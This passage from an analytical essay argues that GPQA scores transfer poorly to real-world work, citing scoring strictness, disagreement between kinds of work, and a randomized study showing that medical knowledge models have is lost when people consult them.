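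In October 2025, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* described the same division in GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Models came close to professionals when the prompt contained all the necessary context, but did less well in occupations where people have to work out what a client really wants. A year and several model generations later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted. This is his opinion, based on use and other people's reports, but it fits the low score at Epoch AI. GPQA doesn't test this ability, because each question states everything relevant and the answer is a single letter.

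### How strictly the work is judged

Some tests of real work report much lower percentages than Epoch AI's. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks. The facts are scattered over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. In June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks.

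The percentage of real-world tasks a model completes depends heavily on the scoring rule. If each task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each of them 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks (0.84²⁰). Counting only those tasks as complete can be reasonable, since the client may well need all 20 requirements met. But 3% of tasks completed and 84% of requirements met could describe the same work, and neither should be compared directly with a GPQA score, because the units differ.

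The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, and people judge whether a client would accept the result in place of a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of projects and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best model when the test came out. GPT-5.5 scores 93% on GPQA Diamond, so that score can't be read as the share of expert work the model can do. The models with the highest GPQA scores might still complete the most projects, and completion rates have been rising quickly along with benchmark scores.

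### Which kind of work?

"Real work" may also be too broad to serve as a single criterion. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, and had more than twice its pass rate on a set of legal assignments. Epoch AI found the opposite order. Companies choose which results to announce, but OpenAI's ranking has some outside support. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, though they called it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out industries like government and real estate, where they expect the best models to matter less.

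Disagreement between kinds of work limits how well any single score can do. If two kinds of work correlate at *q* across models, the highest correlation that one score can have with both of them equally is

√((1 + *q*) / 2)

If success at legal work were unrelated to success at research planning among the leading models, *q* would be 0, and no single score, whether from GPQA, the Epoch Capabilities Index or any other benchmark, could correlate at more than 0.71 with both. Lee shows the same split within benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index and set the record in mathematics, with 170, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. An employer with a specific job in mind would do better to look at the closest available test, or to try several models on last month's work, than to rely on an overall score.

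### A person between the model and the task

All these studies measure what the model produces on its own. But often a person describes a problem to a model, reads the reply and decides what to do, and they may decide badly even if the model could answer correctly on its own. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, and other colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to medical interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked them what condition might be responsible and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

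| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. The models evidently had the knowledge, but most of it was lost in their conversations with participants. Participants often left out important symptoms, and some models named a relevant condition that the participant then didn't include in the final answer. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the result can't be due to differences in who chooses to consult a chatbot.

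The three models are now several generations old, and a newer one might ask about the missing symptoms. Asking is a separate skill that neither a medical exam nor GPQA measures, because exam questions already contain the relevant symptoms or data. The study doesn't contradict the narrow claim about GPQA, since the models did answer well when they received the full scenario. But it does undermine the inference that if a model knows graduate-level science, the people who use it will get graduate-level science right.

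Rein and colleagues built GPQA for experiments in which non-experts supervise a model's answers to questions they can't reliably answer themselves. If the non-expert could paste in the whole question, such an experiment would not test how well they can describe a problem to the model. An experiment closer to ordinary use would give the person a laboratory result or a faulty experiment to describe in their own words, then score both their final decision and the model's answer to the complete question.
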